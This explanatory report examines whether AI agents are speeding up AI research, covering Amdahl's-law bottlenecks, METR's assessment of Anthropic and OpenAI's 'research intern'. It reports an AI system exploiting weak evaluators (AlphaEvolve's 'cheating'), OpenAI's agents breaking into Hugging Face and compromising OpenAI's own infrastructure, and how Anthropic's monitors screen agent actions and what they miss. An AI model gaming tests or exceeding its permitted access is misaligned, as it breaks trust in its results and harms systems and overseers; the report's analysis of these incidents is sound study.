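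An agent can also exploit a weak test. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and saw a "cheating phenomenon". For instance, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere might check it only at selected points. A program can then score well with a function that is negative between those points. The more attempts the system makes, the more likely it is to find such a gap.

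Developers can look for gaming directly. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar system in which a second agent reviews each program and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function. This should catch obvious tricks, but it will catch fewer subtle ones if the two agents tend to make the same mistakes, as different language models often do.

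Georgiev and colleagues' work also shows how much checking people may still have to do. For one problem in three dimensions, other AI tools proved that AlphaEvolve's construction worked and turned the proof into a form that software could verify. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the verification tool, so the mathematicians checked it by hand. They also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt. On one problem, it fell well short of the best known construction until they told it what size was possible, which they knew only because other mathematicians had already solved the problem.

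### Runs that nobody can repeat freely

Large training runs are too expensive and slow for trial and error. Ten consecutive three-month runs would take two and a half years. Laboratories therefore have to use smaller experiments to decide what to include in a large run, but a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one or make it worse.

It is unclear how serious this problem is. GovAI says small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and may get better at it. Long training runs also matter less if a developer can keep improving the same model after its initial training.

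Most of the computing goes into work that is easier to repeat than a final training run. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% went to experiments. But experiments here include any training that didn't feed directly into a released model, so they may include some very large runs that OpenAI couldn't have easily repeated either.

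### The work that stays at human speed

If people still have to read results and choose directions, they limit how fast research can go. Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of computer performance, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share f of the work runs s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 20 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
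|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

If AI does 90% of the work 20 times faster and the other 10% stays at human speed, research goes 6.9 times faster. If people also have to track down the AI's false results, and this raises their work from 10% to 15% of the original total, the speed-up falls to 5.1 times.

AlphaEvolve's speedup of a kernel used to train Gemini illustrates the law. The kernel became 23% faster on average, but training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the kernel took up about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5%.

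Cunningham and colleagues use similar arithmetic in their model of AI progress. If AI improves one part of the training process and not another, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, because the neglected part becomes nearly all of the cost. They call this a "growth spurt". A spurt also ends when the part that AI is improving reaches its limit. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only double in speed. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and least where it takes many, such as in designing new model architectures. People could also remain a bottleneck if AI lacks "taste".

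They then roughly estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power only if each one-point rise in a widely used index of AI capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. The 9% is based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. If those reports leave out time that people later lose to false results, the true figure is lower.

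*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also treats human checking as the bottleneck but reaches a less reassuring conclusion. In its model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while checking gets more expensive because the results of longer tasks take longer to appear and few experts can judge them. Firms respond by using unchecked work instead of slowing down. A laboratory that did the same would run more experiments and accept more false results, so its apparent output would grow faster than its real progress.

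GovAI gives two reasons to doubt that such bottlenecks rule out an explosion. First, AI research suits automation better than most fields, because agents can quickly test a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Second, tasks that are hard to automate "need not prevent" an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. The human share of the work in Amdahl's law isn't fixed. If AI takes on half of the remaining human work, so that people do 5% instead of 10%, the speed-up in the example rises from 6.9 to 10.3. If the human share halves again, to 2.5%, the speed-up reaches 13.6.

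This is a good objection to treating today's human share as permanent. But the evidence for it is indirect, as GovAI acknowledges, and comes from a model in which AI automates both hardware and software research. GovAI also estimates that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, but only after full automation and if no other bottleneck appears. That estimate therefore can't show whether unreliable agents would reach full automation.

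### How much of the value cheap checks cover

Much of this disagreement is about what share of research value quick, reliable tests can cover. If we listed every advance that went into a new model and weighted each by how much it improved the model, this would be the share of the total weight that came from advances such a test could have picked out.

If much of a laboratory's research is easy to check, agents that usually fail can still speed it up a great deal. If little of it is, they will mostly speed up work that wasn't holding the laboratory back. Greenblatt thinks that little of the AI companies' research is easy to check. GovAI emphasises how quickly agents can test changes, but says there is no data on which tasks will resist automation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, another 2026 paper, similarly argues that current evaluations do not identify how better research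 ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

The share of a laboratory's tasks that an agent can complete is a misleading measure of how much it contributes to progress. An agent might complete 90% of the tasks while the remaining 10%, such as deciding what to train next, produced most of the improvement. The agent's tasks could also produce most of the improvement, if most progress comes from many small gains that can be measured with a score.

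The share can also change. Novikov and colleagues expect the success of systems like AlphaEvolve to encourage people to build more automatic evaluators, and agents can help write them. Better ways of predicting the results of large runs from small ones would let researchers test some of their most expensive decisions cheaply. But evaluators written by agents also need checking, because a mistake in an evaluator affects every result it scores.

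Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress might accelerate on tasks that are easy to verify, including improving algorithms, much of coding and many parts of mathematics, without a similar acceleration in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. Easy verification would then be enough for AI research itself to improve rapidly, while unreliability continued to hold back automation elsewhere.

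## What AI research at the laboratories shows so far

AI agents seem to be speeding up AI research already, even though they still need frequent help from people. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If that is right, AI can speed up research substantially before it is reliable enough to work alone. But the assessment covers only one company, and outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

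### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave them data on training, computing and the results of unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's summary that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

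The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.4, Anthropic would have made about 17 months of progress in a year instead of 23.

Much of the case also rests on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. That reading is much harder to defend given the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

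METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It is much less sure about the 80% attributed to AI, and it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI did cause 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times.

METR also notes that its index mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

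Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

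### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the benchmark trend suggests. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The Decoder reports that the median answer in an earlier staff survey was four times, and that engineers were producing eight times as much code. Anthropic says the code figure overstates the productivity gain.

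| Measure at Anthropic | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, October 2026 | 12 times |
| Amount of code engineers produce | 8 times |
| Staff's estimate of their own productivity, earlier survey | 4 times |
| Pace of model improvement, METR | 1.9 times |
| Pace of model improvement, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| Pace of model improvement, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
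| Pace of model improvement, METR, with other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the company faster by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such effects.

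The high and low figures could still both be right. If AI made staff 12 times faster at half of the company's research and no faster at the other half, the overall speed-up would be 1.8 times under Amdahl's law. That second half might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which results to believe.

METR's estimate is higher than the system-card estimate for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. The size of these revisions over a few weeks shows how much the estimate depends on a small number of recent models.

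### Leading a quarter of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

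In Anthropic's index, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in August. None of it reached AL5, the level at which AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to make the ratings.

The rise to 26% is consistent with the Opus 5.5 system card, which came out the same month and found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The index measures how people and AI divide up the work, while the system card estimates how fast the models improve. If AI made the 26% it leads go ten times as fast and changed nothing else, the work as a whole would go only 1.3 times as fast. If AI also made the 64% on which it collaborates go 1.5 times as fast, the overall speedup would be 1.8 times, still short of a doubling.

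Research that Claude led in August may also not affect a finished model for months. The work it leads may be less valuable than the rest, since an agent that takes over routine debugging raises the index as much as one that takes over equally large decisions about training.

Anthropic's account of its monitoring shows that people look directly at very little of its AI agents' work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions over the month. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious.

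This is close to the targeted oversight that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend instead of checking everything. However, the monitors look for threatening behaviour, so an agent that misread an experiment and reported a false conclusion would probably get past both. The low blocking rate therefore doesn't measure how often the research is right.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report also differed on how close AI had brought the company to doubling its research speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration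 of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

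The company's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But these figures don't measure useful output, because an agent that spends all night on a failed approach raises them too.

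Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though some of that increase must come from growth in computing power. Changes in how often staff sought help from colleagues are better evidence that AI was helping in practice. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for fixing colleagues' experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main support channel also declined, and they do not appear to have moved to another channel staffed by people.

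OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six types: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents did more of every type in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text they produced. This is what one would expect if people give agents work they can check and choose the direction themselves.

To estimate how often agents succeed, OpenAI used another AI agent to classify researchers' sessions and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded on 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

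This doesn't contradict the claim about an intern, since interns need supervision. But it does mean that researchers can't leave the system alone with half a day's work and expect a usable result every time. How much the interventions reduce the benefit depends on how long they take, which OpenAI doesn't report. If a six-hour task needs three ten-minute corrections, most of the six hours is still saved, but a long search for a hidden bug could take up all the time saved.

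### Naam's 15-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that AI is much further from doing research alone than benchmarks suggest. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, he points out, agents succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes from January to July, and he found that July's results were similar to the average.

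Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is about three hours, or 12 times as long. Naam estimated that OpenAI's newer models would score higher still, at about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He extrapolated those figures from the models' scores on the Epoch index, using Epoch's rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points.

Naam acknowledges that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable. A METR task comes with complete instructions and a defined way to score it. A researcher's request may leave out part of what she wants, and she may step in because she has changed her mind. Naam's measure counts her stepping in as a failure to finish unaided, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

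The horizon can also stay flat while models improve. OpenAI says researchers increasingly give agents higher-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by how long a person would need only partly corrects for this shift, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The sessions also used whichever models researchers were working with at the time, so the seven-month average understates what the best model could do at the end.

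Even so, the data are better evidence of how long agents work in a real laboratory before somebody steps in than METR's tests are. The dispute is about what the data imply. Naam is right that full automation would require completing a great many tasks in a row. If an agent had an 86% chance of completing each task, and its failures were independent, it would complete ten in a row without help only 22% of the time.

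But a researcher who is there to help doesn't need the AI to succeed at every task. In 100 tasks of 15 minutes each, she would step in about 14 times. If each intervention took as long as doing the task herself, she would spend three and a half hours on work that would otherwise take 25. Giving instructions and checking the results would add to her time, but failures that ruin an unsupervised project can delay a supervised one very little. That is probably why OpenAI's short horizon and METR's estimate of a large speed-up at Anthropic can both be right.

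### A failure that stopped training

In one well-documented case, unreliable agents directly slowed AI research. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with heavy restrictions.

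OpenAI says its use of computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. It also paused this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Most of the experiments on the strongest models between 20 July and 6 August tested new safety and security measures. In Rabanser and colleagues' terms, this was a failure of safety, which their overall reliability score leaves out.

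Later restrictions slowed research less than the drop in work on the strongest model suggests. On 7 August OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, this time because of the model's hacking ability. Computing for Astra-class experiments fell another 59% in the following week, but researchers' shift to other models offset about 85% of the decline. A laboratory can often redirect its computing when one model becomes too risky to use freely, though it may learn less from experiments on weaker models.

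### Work with a test and work without one

The largest reported gains come from tasks with a clear score. Anthropic reports that on an internal test, where an agent must speed up the code that trains a small model, the speed-up Claude models achieved rose from about three times to about 52 times. A wrong answer does little harm here, because software can time the new code and check that it still trains the model properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another research problem with a numerical score, on which agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%.

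These results give little evidence of how much faster whole models improve. Heavily optimised training code leaves much less room for improvement than a test program does. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

Agents have done worse when experts judged the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the original authors may favour their own approach. But the agents could write and run the experiments, so better coding alone would not have fixed what the authors objected to.

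In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many have proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step, and others have only ordinary written arguments. For a result with a Lean proof, a reader mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem claimed, so others may be able to use it almost at once. For the rest, somebody has to follow the whole argument, which may take specialists months, and OpenAI warns that those results could contain errors.

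Even when answers can be checked, a model still has to find a correct one. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős in a run with a fixed budget, and reportedly five across all attempts. More attempts helped, as expected from pass@k, but still left more than 90% of the problems unsolved.

Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon make the kind of progress in AI research that it has made in mathematics. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by noahpinion, quotes his argument that both fields contain many fairly easy gains for a system persistent enough to try everything. This argument fits METR's finding of rapid improvement on well-defined tasks, but it fits less well with the results from Kirgis and colleagues, because a persistent agent also needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. AI research has many numerical scores, but it has no equivalent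 of the proof checker Lean for deciding whether an experiment supports a conclusion.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, although it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". According to McCandlish's summary of the report, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

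An acceleration that AI helped cause may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's compute was still growing during the period METR studied. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI, but this loop weakens if each improvement is harder to find than the last. They roughly estimate that each point on the capability index makes research about 9% more productive, and that the loop would need 15% to keep accelerating without more staff or computing.

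To illustrate that shortfall, suppose each point takes 15% more research than the one before but makes research only 9% more productive. With fixed staff and computing, each point then takes about 5.5% longer than the last, and the pace halves after about 13 points. If each point made research 20% more productive instead, each would take about 4% less time than the last, and progress would keep accelerating.

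On these figures, the effect of AI on research would have to be about 1.7 times as large for the loop to sustain itself. Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. They found that progress has accelerated but each unit of it now costs more, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

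METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

The report still surprised many close observers. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. The AI Futures Project and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have since published new forecasts, and Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi gives slightly less than even odds that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He warns that small changes in the assumed acceleration can shift such dates a lot.

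Like the staff polls, Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure relies on engineers' own estimates, which may be too high. A rise to 15% would remove the shortfall only if Cunningham and colleagues are right about how quickly research gets harder. Their estimate of that is also rough, so the figure needed could be well above or below 15%.
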